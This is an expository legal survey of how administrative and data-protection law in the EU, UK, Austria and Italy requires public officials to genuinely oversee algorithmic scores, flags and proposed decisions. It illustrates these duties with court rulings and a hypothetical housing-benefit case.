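# Human oversight duties of officials who use algorithmic outputs in public decisions

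## Who decides when a public official uses an algorithm

Public authorities in many countries use software to help decide individual cases, such as whether a family gets housing benefit, how much tax a household owes, or whether a visa applicant may enter. The software produces an algorithmic output, which may be a score, flag, ranking, proposed decision or draft text, and an official signs the decision. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, disregard, reverse or stop what such a system does. Oversight law turns that ability into duties. It governs what the official must look at before signing, when she may or must override (depart from) the output, and who answers for the result.

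Few countries have written entirely new law for officials' use of algorithms. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, compared eleven legal systems, including those of Italy, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and China. All of them use some automation in everyday administration, but most have no general statute that authorises it. The older law of administrative decisions therefore still supplies most of the rules, and the newer rules can be understood only in light of it.

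### How an administrative decision comes about

An administrative decision is an act by which a public authority settles a person's rights or duties in an individual case. A statute gives the authority, say a city's benefits office, the power to grant, refuse or withdraw something, and the authority can do only what the statute allows. An official exercises this power on the authority's behalf. She establishes the facts, hears the person if the outcome will hurt them, applies the rule and writes down her reasons. The person can challenge the decision in court, where judges test it largely through those reasons, because they connect the facts to the rule.

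Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights combines several of these guarantees in a right to good administration, which includes the right to be heard and the authority's duty to give reasons. In *AI and Public Administration*, Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová (2026) base the case for keeping people in charge of public authority on democratic legitimacy and accountability.

Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act requires an authorised person to approve a written decision by signing it, and the decision must carry that person's name. The Austrian Constitutional Court has accepted automated decisions in principle, but only under a specific law that assigns the decision to the competent authority and waives the signature. Austrian tax law does this by treating decisions produced by the tax authority's computers as approved by the authority, without a signature, even if no person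 has looked at the file.

Using software does not in itself change the basic requirements for public decisions. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, start from the premise that these decisions must remain lawful and accountable however fast the technology develops, and national law mostly supports this. In France, a human decision-maker must effectively assess what the affected person has submitted. In the Netherlands, the authority's reasons must explain what part the system played, which choices the authority made about the input data, and how those choices led to the outcome. It is less clear whether such existing rules are enough, and the Council of Europe's *New report on the interplay between artificial intelligence and administrative law* (2022), which draws on answers from 24 member states, treats the question as open. The rules' effectiveness also depends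 on the courts. China's personal-information law gives people a formal right to an explanation of automated public decisions, but Ferrari Zumbini reports that no citizen there has taken the government to court over one.

### Where the software comes in

Officials can use software on a case long before anyone thinks of it as a decision. After Brexit, the UK Home Office (the interior ministry) had to process more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay. It used software to sort them by complexity and pass the harder ones to more senior caseworkers. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, calls this triage, after the sorting of patients in an emergency room.

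A tool that only sorts cases can still affect their outcomes. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office ran a "visa streaming" tool, which used nationality, among other factors, to assign applicants one of three risk levels. The risk level determined how closely an officer examined the application. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. The reply was accurate in that an officer signed every refusal, but applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) explains that a triage system determines "the type or quality of human judgement" that a case receives.

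Scores and flags go further, because they cast suspicion on a particular person. Since 2019 the Home Office has used software to sort couples who plan to marry into green and red, to find sham marriages. A red result can lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days, all before any official has decided anything about the couple's rights.

Other systems propose the outcome. Denmark values homes for tax purposes with a model that picks 10 to 15 comparable sales, adjusts their prices, corrects for differences such as floor area and year of construction, and multiplies the result by the property's weighted area. In the final step, staff review unusual features that the model missed. Drafting tools are used at the end of the process. Nešpor and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of public managers already used generative AI tools and a further 44% expected to. Drafting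 is more than clerical work because a court will read the statement of reasons, and a fluent statement can describe a weighing of the evidence that never took place.

A decision is solely automated when no person plays a legally significant part in it. The regulation that sets up ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, provides for the system to issue an authorisation automatically when checks against the databases produce no hit. If there is a hit, staff in a national unit decide. Norway similarly lets software approve family-immigration and citizenship applications but not refuse them on its own, so a caseworker handles the rest.

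Most public use of software is partial automation, which is harder for the law to deal with than full automation. The official can contribute almost nothing to a decision that she still signs. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes automation bias as overreliance on a machine's output that persists despite "warning signals" from other sources.

How much the official still has to do also depends on the kind of software. People write the rules of a rule-based system, so a reader can check each rule against the statute. A learned model extracts a statistical pattern from past cases, and its output means roughly that this file resembles files that turned out a certain way. That may be a good reason to look closer, but it is not enough for a decision, because no benefits statute makes resemblance an offence. The Austrian rulings on automated decisions concerned deterministic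 software, and how they apply to learned systems is still disputed there.

The kind of decision matters as much. In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. For example, a claimant who has reached the required age and paid the contributions gets the pension. In a discretionary decision, the official may choose between lawful outcomes and has to consider which one suits the case. Several legislatures allow full automation only for bound decisions, which seem best suited to it. But even in a bound decision, someone has to find out facts such as what a person earned or where they live, and an algorithmic output is very often a claim about such facts.

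### A duty on the decision or a duty on the system

Lawmakers who want an official to stay in charge must choose what triggers the duty of oversight. They can attach it to the decision itself, so that whoever suspends a benefit must have considered the case and must answer for the result, whether the suggestion came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a colleague. Italy did this in 2025 with a law that leaves the human decision-maker "solely responsible". Here, "human-centric model" means a rule that keeps a human responsible for the public decision whatever the software's risk class.

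Alternatively, lawmakers can sort systems, uses or decisions into classes and make the duties depend on the class. The best-known example of this risk-tier approach is the EU's 2024 AI Act, whose strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. Nešpor and colleagues point out that the Act singles out particular areas, such as law enforcement, asylum and welfare services, so Ferrari Zumbini's statement that it classes AI used by public administrations as high-risk is too broad.

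Palmiotto identifies two tests in EU law for when special safeguards apply. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, they depend on whether the *decision* is solely automated. Under the AI Act, they depend on whether the *system* poses a high risk. Software that only passes files to caseworkers meets neither test, but she argues that it can still harm people's fundamental rights, as the visa tool showed. A year earlier, in 2023, *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* found that the law covered fully automated decisions but not those involving a human. The AI Act has since narrowed that gap, but only for the classes of system it covers.

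A duty attached to the decision applies only once there is a decision, so it does little for a person whom software has selected for a house visit. It also does not cover the company that built the software. A duty attached to a class of systems can cover that company and require it to design a product that an official is able to question. But it does not cover a system that falls just outside the class, however seriously the output affects someone.

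The AI Act and the Italian law both claim to be "human-centric", but different facts trigger the official's duty under each. The term spread through two 2019 texts, the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which was revised in 2024, and the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed. The guidelines used it to cover two ideas: AI should serve people and respect their dignity, and people should be able to oversee AI. The AI Act adopted the term and lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes.

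Some critics think the word "anthropocentric" is too vague to be useful in a statute. *Critical view of the introduction of artificial intelligence in the administrative procedure* (2025), a commentary on the 2024 bill that preceded Italy's law, objects that every human-made tool is "anthropocentric" by definition, even the handle of a hammer. This seems right about the slogan, since a judge could not do much with a bare command to be human-centric. The objection is weaker against a rule that names the person who must decide and makes her answerable, because a court can check whether she made the decision.

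Estonia and Sweden already run some administrative tasks without an official, and Nešpor and colleagues conclude that the agreement on human-led authority is "more theoretical than absolute". Human control also does not prevent abuse by itself. In June 2022, local authorities in the Chinese province of Henan overrode the health code system and gave red COVID codes to hundreds of people who planned to protest over a banking scandal. The codes barred them from travelling.

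### The caseworker and the flag

Applying the laws to one invented case makes them easier to compare. A caseworker in a city's housing office opens a file and finds a flag indicating that a housing benefit recipient has probably under-reported his income, along with a proposal to suspend payment from next month. She can accept the proposal, change it or drop it. The benefits statute allows the office to suspend payment when it has good grounds to doubt the declared income, but does not require it to.

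In version A, the flag comes from a model that the city trained on the results of past investigations. The model gives the caseworker a high probability but no legal ground. In version B, the flag comes from fixed rules. The software compares the income the recipient declared with the wages his employer reported to the tax office, and raises a flag whenever the gap exceeds a set margin for three months in a row.

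Either flag can be wrong. In version B, the employer may have paid wages it owed from last year or entered them under the wrong person's number. In version A, the model may have learned whom inspectors used to suspect rather than who under-reported. Even a correct flag establishes only the fact that a tenant under-reported his income. The official still has discretion over whether to stop his rent money now or write to him first and wait two weeks for payslips.

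Lawyers call decisions that take something away, such as a suspension, restrictive. De Bellis (2026), in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, finds a general trend across the legal systems she compares towards stronger human oversight and a wider duty to give reasons as automation increases. How far that trend helps this tenant depends on what his caseworker must do before she signs, which varies from one law to the next and can also differ between the two versions. A duty attached to the decision binds her in both versions, but a duty attached to a class of AI systems may apply in version A and not in version B, because software that only applies fixed rules may not count as AI.

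## When an official's part in a decision counts under data protection law

The tenant whose housing benefit is about to stop has one protection that applies across the European Union, whatever software his city uses. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes about a person without real human participation. It binds the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, which here is the city. The caseworker has no personal duty under it, but the city's compliance depends on what she does with the file, so courts and regulators must often assess how much officials in her position decide.

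### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Suspending a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Automated processing doesn't have to involve machine learning, so a program that subtracts one income figure from another also counts.

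Although Article 22 is worded as a right, it lays down a prohibition in principle, which a controller can breach even if the person never invokes it. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment after the company it concerned. The ruling matters in a benefits office, where a claimant may not know that software has scored him.

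The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A public authority can rarely rely on contract or consent. A benefit claimant has no contract with the city, and the GDPR's preamble treats consent given to a public authority as doubtful because someone who depends on the authority is hardly free to refuse. Public authorities therefore usually need authorisation by law. The preamble says such a law may cover the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion, so a parliament that wanted software to suspend benefits on its own could try to write one.

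A law that authorises solely automated decisions must also lay down safeguards. Article 22(3) lists the minimum, which is the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Its wording covers only decisions based on contract or consent, but the CJEU reads the same minimum into authorising laws. The court also expects these laws to require suitable statistical methods, measures that reduce and correct errors, and protection against discriminatory effects. The processing must still satisfy the GDPR's general principles, so a parliament cannot use this exception to legalise profiling that breaches them. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive categories, which benefit files often contain.

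The legal result therefore depends on when an official becomes involved. If she genuinely decides the case before anything happens to the claimant, the ban does not apply and the authority needs no special statute. If she only looks at the case afterwards, because the claimant objected, the decision was automated and a public authority will normally need a law that authorised it. A good complaints procedure does not make up for the lack of such a law.

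### What counts as taking part

The GDPR does not define human involvement. Regulators use the test in guidelines finalised in February 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines. Under them, oversight must be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

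Authority means that the official may depart from the output. Competence means that the official knows enough about the benefit rules and the software to see when to do so. A public body can document both with a job description and a training record. Actual consideration is harder to prove, since it may take a few minutes and leave no trace beyond a signature. In the Working Party's example of this element, someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. That decision is still solely automated, even if a person signs it. In its guidelines, the Working Party also tells controllers to record, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing, how far people are involved and at what stage.

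This test concerns the person who signs the decision at the end of the process. The SCHUFA judgment added a second question about what happened earlier.

### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan, assuming that people with similar characteristics will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but it withheld the factors in the calculation and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions, a defence much like the one the UK Home Office had given for its visa tool.

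The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU considered the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. It found the term "decision" broad enough to include calculating a probability. The second condition was met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks rejected loan applicants with a poor score in almost all cases. The score therefore affected applicants significantly, even though a bank decided whether to grant the loan. The CJEU held that establishing the score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

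The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the company that knew how the score was calculated would not have to explain its logic to the applicant. The bank might have to, but it would generally not have the information.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out how much depends on the finding about the banks, because whether the score counts as a decision depends on how its recipients use it. The same score could be a decision for one lender and only information for another, so a court has to determine how the lender in question uses it.

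The judgment makes an official's signature a weaker defence. If an office suspends benefits in nearly every case that its software flags, the flag itself may be the decision, even if a caseworker signs afterwards. In that case, the authority needs a law that authorises automated decisions. Without one, it is breaching Article 22, however the form describes the caseworker's role.

How far this reasoning extends to public offices is debatable. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and its concern about missing information is weaker when the same authority runs the software and signs the decision, because that authority can explain both. Its other concern, that a narrow reading would let controllers avoid Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step, applies to a public office at least as much as to a bank.

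Strong reliance is harder to prove. A caseworker who follows the software in 98 cases out of 100 may be signing without looking, or she may be checking every file and finding that the software is usually right. The high rate of agreement can justify suspicion, as it did with the banks, but to tell which is happening, a court would need to know what else she looked at and whether it could have changed her mind.

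### What the authority must be able to explain

If a decision falls under Article 22, the person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained this requirement in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency's automated assessment found she was not creditworthy enough.

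The judges held that the controller must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Sending her the formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs her interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy. National law may not replace this weighing with a rule that generally excludes access.

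This gives the official a practical reason to understand the output, since an office that cannot tell a claimant which facts about him counted probably has not told its caseworkers either. The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, which applies under different conditions, and Italian administrative judges have drawn on Article 22 of the GDPR to set their own standards for algorithmic decisions.

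### Did the Austrian counsellors decide?

Austrian courts considered these rules in a case about the public employment service, the AMS, where people clearly did take part in decisions. From 2016 the AMS developed a statistical system known as AMAS to estimate jobseekers' prospects. According to the 2023 ruling of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*), the model calculated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a set future period. The inputs were age group, gender, group of countries of nationality, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered. The system then placed each jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low prospects.

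The counsellor was to use that result as the starting point for a conversation with the jobseeker and then agree a support strategy with them. The AMS presented the score as a second opinion, and the counsellor had the final say over the jobseeker's group. She could also consider matters the model ignored, such as motivation, addiction, debts and housing. If the jobseeker disagreed with the assessment, the counsellor had to record this in the support agreement. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides on AI in public administration, lists further safeguards, including training against bias, an ombuds office and monitoring to detect counsellors who routinely adopted the values.

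The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for counsellors from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision. But the guidelines gave jobseekers no enforceable rights, and the authority thought some decisions might still be based on the profile alone.

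In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, the court of first instance, lifted the ban. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the guidelines left the decision with the counsellor. The authority had argued that shorter appointments would lead counsellors to adopt the score routinely. The court treated the question of whether the AMS prevented misuse as separate from whether the processing was lawful, which was the question before it.

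The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for SCHUFA and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed that the employment service's statute was a sufficient basis for processing the data, including the health data, but overturned the lower court on Article 22. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if it decisively determines which group a jobseeker goes into and so affects the jobseeker significantly. This is true even if a counsellor has the final say, as the bank did in SCHUFA. Guidelines and training might show that the grouping did not rest exclusively on the score, but the score could still have been decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors counted, or how much, so the judges sent the case back. They also observed that the employment service's statute did not authorise such a decision, and left open whether another legal basis existed.

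The judges classed the counselling as a private-law service in which the AMS exercised no public power, and jobseekers had no legal claim to any particular support measure. Putting someone in the "low" group was therefore not an administrative decision, but it could still be a decision under Article 22. Data protection law can thus protect people at a stage where they often have nothing to challenge under administrative law.

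On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, reports that the court ruled this way because counsellors kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the system's recommendations. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

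It is hard to say how well this fits the 2023 ruling. The higher court had said that a final say was not enough, so authority to override the score cannot justify the result by itself. The reference to additional information is the stronger ground, because a counsellor who learns about debts or an addiction has information that the model lacked. It is unknown whether counsellors would have used such information often enough to keep the score from being decisive, because compulsory use never began. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all the data after the ban and that the project is over. Austria therefore has a ruling that approves a design for human oversight, but no evidence of how the design would have worked.

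### The British rewrite and the EU proposal

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government may also make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not.

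The larger change is that an authority in the UK may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, without a specific law that authorises it, if it offers safeguards. It must inform the person about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Something like the old ban on such decisions still applies where they rely on sensitive data such as health information. For other data, an official may now be involved only after the decision, and may never look at the case of a claimant who does not object.

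For partly automated decisions, the test of involvement still determines whether the safeguards apply. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, explained the test in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it wrote for the old rule. Under that guidance, reviewers must have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. This is close to the Working Party's test, and the Act's use of "meaningful" suggests that it will carry over. SCHUFA may not carry over, because it postdates Brexit and British courts can take it into account but need not follow it. The duty to consider the extent of profiling could lead them to similar results in some cases.

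In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission also proposed redrafting Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The exception for decisions that a law authorises would stay, so the proposal would change much more for banks and online shops than for benefits offices. The present text applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a new one.

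### Conditions for oversight that works

Legal tests concern whether a person took part in a decision, not whether her part did any good. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), addresses the latter and sets a higher standard than Article 22. The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, and its paper does not bind national authorities and expressly offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions. A competent official who considers the whole file and then wrongly overrides a correct output has therefore taken part meaningfully under the Working Party's test, but not by the EDPS's definition.

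Much of the EDPS paper addresses mistaken assumptions that organisations make, such as the belief that a decision is not automated as long as a person supervises the system. The EDPS points out that the output often reflects earlier choices about which data matter and what follows from them. An official who accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it has, in its view, in effect left the decision to the machine. Where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the authority should treat the system as if it operated on its own and organise oversight accordingly. The authority would then not have to settle how strongly its officials relied on the system, at least for planning purposes.

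Another assumption is that officials with formal authority will use it. They may not, because they fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, or because they feel less expert than the system. Sometimes the authority is missing. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, standardised school grades with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

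The EDPS also warns against assuming that software will hand over difficult cases to a person, so developers have to build this in. In the EDPS's example, a system that checks welfare eligibility should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income, and pass the case on where necessary.

The conditions that the EDPS sets for organisations are mostly ordinary matters of management. Officials need stable and fair working conditions, training, support and enough time for each review. They need a clear interface and explained outputs. They also need relevant expertise and what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions". The organisation should audit the oversight, check samples of decisions and collect feedback from the people affected. It should not use the official as a fallback who takes the blame when the system fails. The paper refers to Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple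 zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the damage to protect the technology's reputation.

Most of these conditions, such as the time available and the design of the screen, are outside a caseworker's control. This fits the GDPR, which places the duty on the controller and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

### The caseworker's signature

In the housing case, suspending payment clearly has legal effects, so whether Article 22 applies depends on the caseworker's part in the decision. She has the authority to drop the proposal. If she opens the file, checks the tenant's past declarations, notices that his employer changed its payroll provider in the spring, and writes to him before deciding, she has also used her own judgment on the facts. Article 22 does not prohibit her from then suspending payment. If instead she has forty flagged files to clear in a morning and approves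 each one from the summary screen, the decision is solely automated, and the city is in breach unless a law authorises automated suspensions, with safeguards.

The flag itself may also count as a decision, even before the caseworker opens the file. If the office's records show that payment stops in nearly every flagged case, the tenant can invoke the SCHUFA judgment, and the city would have to show what else its caseworkers considered. A short note in each file on what the caseworker checked and why she agreed would help the city more than a line in the staff manual saying she has the final say.

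Article 22 applies to both the learned model in version A and the fixed rules in version B, but they differ in how easily the city can explain the result to the tenant. In version B, the city can tell him that his employer reported more than he declared for three months in a row, and by how much, and he can answer with payslips. In version A, it would have to tell him which facts about him raised the probability and how far other facts would have lowered it, and it may need help from whoever built the model to do so. A caseworker who also lacks that information would find it hard to show that she was competent to disagree with the model's output.

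In a British city, the office could let the software suspend the payment by itself if the decision used no health or other sensitive data. The tenant could demand that a person review the decision, but he might already have missed a rent payment by then.

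## How Italy makes the official solely responsible

A few months after the British parliament let authorities take most decisions by software alone, the Italian parliament passed a law that leaves administrative decisions to people. Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is Italy's first general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14, on public administration, has four short paragraphs and no risk classes, so the same rule covers a model that drafts a refusal letter and a model that looks for fraud. The law, published in full in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), has applied since 10 October 2025, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

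Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) point out in *Italy* that the country's Digital Administration Code of 2005 already treats technology as support for decisions that human officials make. A 2016 reform repealed an older provision on automated systems in public decisions.

### What Article 14 requires

The first paragraph allows public bodies to use AI to work more efficiently, finish procedures sooner, and offer people and businesses more and better services. Detecting benefit fraud isn't on the list, but a city could present it as efficiency, so the list probably excludes very little. More importantly, the paragraph requires that people affected be able to find out how the AI works and that its use be traceable. A housing office that acts on a model's flag would therefore have to record that the model played a part, though the law doesn't prescribe how.

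The second paragraph contains the central rule. AI may only be used as a tool to support decisions. Its use must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who "remains solely responsible" for the decisions and procedures in which the authority used AI. Because the rule covers procedures, it also applies to steps taken before the decision is signed, such as an inquiry prompted by a flag. This partly answers the complaint that a duty attached to the decision comes too late for someone whom software has picked out for a house visit. A manager who told her staff always to follow the score, or gave them too little time to do otherwise, would also seem to breach the requirement to respect autonomy, even if an official signed every file.

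Article 14 is less clear about who "the person" is. Law 241 of 1990, Italy's general law on administrative procedure, requires each authority to put an official in charge of every procedure. This official gathers the facts, but someone else, often the head of the office, may sign the decision. A signatory who departs from the official's findings must explain why. If a caseworker checked the flag badly and her superior signed in good faith, Article 14 does not settle which of them is solely responsible. The natural reading is that each is responsible for their own part.

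Article 15, on the courts, is stricter. It reserves to the judge every decision on how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. Article 14 has no such list for officials, so a caseworker may apparently take a fact from an AI system as long as she is free to reject it.

The remaining paragraphs require the authority to adopt technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use AI responsibly and develop the skills to do so. It must do this with the staff, equipment and money it already has.

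Article 3 sets out general principles for the whole law. Its third paragraph requires respect for human autonomy and decision-making power, explainable systems, and human oversight and intervention. The Italian wording refers to AI "systems and models for general purposes", and it is unclear whether "for general purposes" limits only the models or the systems too. If it limits both, a model that a city built only to find under-reported income falls outside this paragraph. Article 14 has no such limit, so it is the safer basis for a claim.

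Article 14 seems to add to EU law, even though another paragraph of Article 3 provides that Law 132 creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. A city could argue otherwise from that paragraph, but Article 14 is about how an authority exercises its own powers, and the AI Act mostly is not. Galetta and D'Ancona also see Article 14's second paragraph as codifying a principle that the administrative courts had already established, which would mean the obligation existed before Law 132.

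Article 14 sets no penalty, and it doesn't make a rubber-stamped decision void. A claimant has to use the ordinary remedy and ask a court to annul the decision as unlawful. The court's ruling would depend largely on the earlier cases.

### The teachers' postings

In 2015 the Italian parliament passed a school reform called the "Buona Scuola" (good school), which included a special plan to recruit teachers. The education ministry used software to assign and transfer them across the country. The program matched teachers to vacant posts by fixed rules, based on their place in the rankings and the locations they had requested. Some teachers with many years of service were sent to areas they had not requested, hundreds of kilometres from home, while colleagues with fewer qualifications got the places they wanted. The ministry's decisions did not explain why, and many teachers sued.

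The regional administrative court for Lazio had objected to algorithmic decision-making itself by 2018, and did so again in September 2019 (judgment 10964/2019). In the court's view, an algorithm can never provide the guarantees of Law 241, however carefully people set it up in advance. Those guarantees include the right to take part in the procedure and to receive reasons, and they presuppose an official who deals with the case.

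The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had already disagreed in April 2019 (judgment 2270/2019). Article 97 of the Constitution requires public administration to run well, and the court held that using a computer to sort many applications by human-written rules serves that aim, at least in "serial or standardised procedures" with verifiable data and no discretion. But it treated the algorithm itself as an administrative rule, which the authority must write to provide a reasonable solution for every possible case, even improbable ones. The authority must also test and update the algorithm, and a court must be able to review all of it. The teachers won because nobody could reconstruct how the software had distributed the posts, which the court considered enough to invalidate the procedure.

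Both courts ruled for teachers but disagreed about what the ministry could do next time. Under the Lazio court's reasoning, the ministry would have had to put officials back in charge of the assignments. Under the Council of State's, it could keep the software if it published the rules and made them work.

In December 2019 the Council of State went further (judgment 8472/2019). It saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions, and it set three requirements for their use, based heavily on the GDPR. The algorithm must be knowable, must not be the only basis of the decision, and must not discriminate. The court repeated these requirements in February 2020 in another teachers' case (881/2020), and they have shaped Italian law ever since.

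According to Galetta and D'Ancona, knowability here requires the authority to explain how the software works in terms that ordinary citizens can follow, and to provide the source code. The person is entitled to "decipher its logic", a right which the judges connected to the authority's general duty to give reasons. The Council of State also rejected the argument that suppliers need to keep their programs confidential, because a company that puts its software at the service of public power has to accept the resulting transparency. This is stricter than the CJEU's approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which weighs trade secrets against access.

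Under the requirement of non-exclusivity, a person must be able to check the automated decision and then validate or refute it. On a strict reading, an official must look at each case before the decision takes effect. On a lenient one, it is enough that an official with the necessary knowledge and power is available and steps in when a check or complaint gives her cause. The April 2019 judgment fits the lenient reading better because it accepted procedures without human intervention. But the December judgment relied on the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and under the GDPR an official who is merely available does not count as taking part. The strict reading is therefore safer for an authority, although it would hardly have been practical for the national assignment of teachers.

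### Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code

Parliament and government first wrote these requirements into statute for companies that compete for public contracts. Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code of 2023 encourages authorities to automate where possible, including with AI, and imposes the Council of State's conditions. Bidders have the right to know that an automated process is affecting them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The process must include a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision". The authority must take measures against errors and discrimination, and publish on its website a list of the technologies it uses.

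Article 30 also requires the authority, when it buys the software, to obtain the source code and documentation and to include maintenance in the contract so that someone corrects errors. An official can only refute an output if she has some means of understanding it, and it's usually too late to obtain that once the supplier has delivered software that can't be inspected.

Galetta and D'Ancona infer from Article 30 that an authority needs someone on its staff who manages the algorithm and can explain it to bidders. An official who can explain an output can also reasonably confirm or reject it. Whether she can explain it is therefore a practical test of oversight, and easier to apply than whether she "considered" it. The test is incomplete, since an official may fully understand how a score was produced and still miss a wrong income figure in the file.

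The article applies only to public contracts. Some Italian scholars argue that its principles should protect anyone who faces an automated administrative decision, and the court cases support this view. For now, though, a construction firm bidding to repair a road has more detailed statutory rights concerning automated decisions than a tenant about to lose rent support.

### Software that isn't AI

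Law 132 uses the AI Act's definition of AI, which covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. A program that only carries out rules written by people, as the teachers' software did, probably falls outside that definition. Article 14 of Law 132 codifies a principle from the teachers' cases, but it probably would not apply to the software in those cases.

The Council of State's requirements still apply to a rule-based system. They cover automated decisions made with any technology, and come from the Constitution, the GDPR and the general law of administrative procedure. An official who uses such a system must be able to check and refute its output, and the claimant may ask for the rules. The rest of Article 14 does not apply, including, most importantly, the authority's express duty to train and equip its staff.

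An official may not know which kind of software she is using, particularly if a supplier has combined fixed rules with a learned component. The *Relazione finale* (2026) of DARA, the Italian government's department for regional affairs, treats the AI Act, Law 132, the GDPR and the Public Contracts Code as overlapping and complementary sources. This approach is sensible because an authority that applies Article 14's requirements to every such tool avoids having to argue about definitions, though it must provide some extra training.

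### What "responsible" means for a civil servant

Article 14 points to liability rules that already apply to Italian civil servants and creates no new kind. These rules begin with Article 28 of the Constitution, which makes officials directly liable for acts that violate people's rights.

Disciplinary liability is owed to the employer. A civil servant who neglects her duties can receive anything from a reprimand to dismissal, even if no one has suffered a loss. Signing proposals without reading the files could be a breach of this kind, as could ignoring an instruction to document the use of AI.

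Civil liability is liability to the person harmed. A tenant who loses his home after a wrongful suspension can claim damages from the city and, in principle, from the official, but the official is personally liable only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. In most cases it therefore makes more sense to sue the city, which also has more money.

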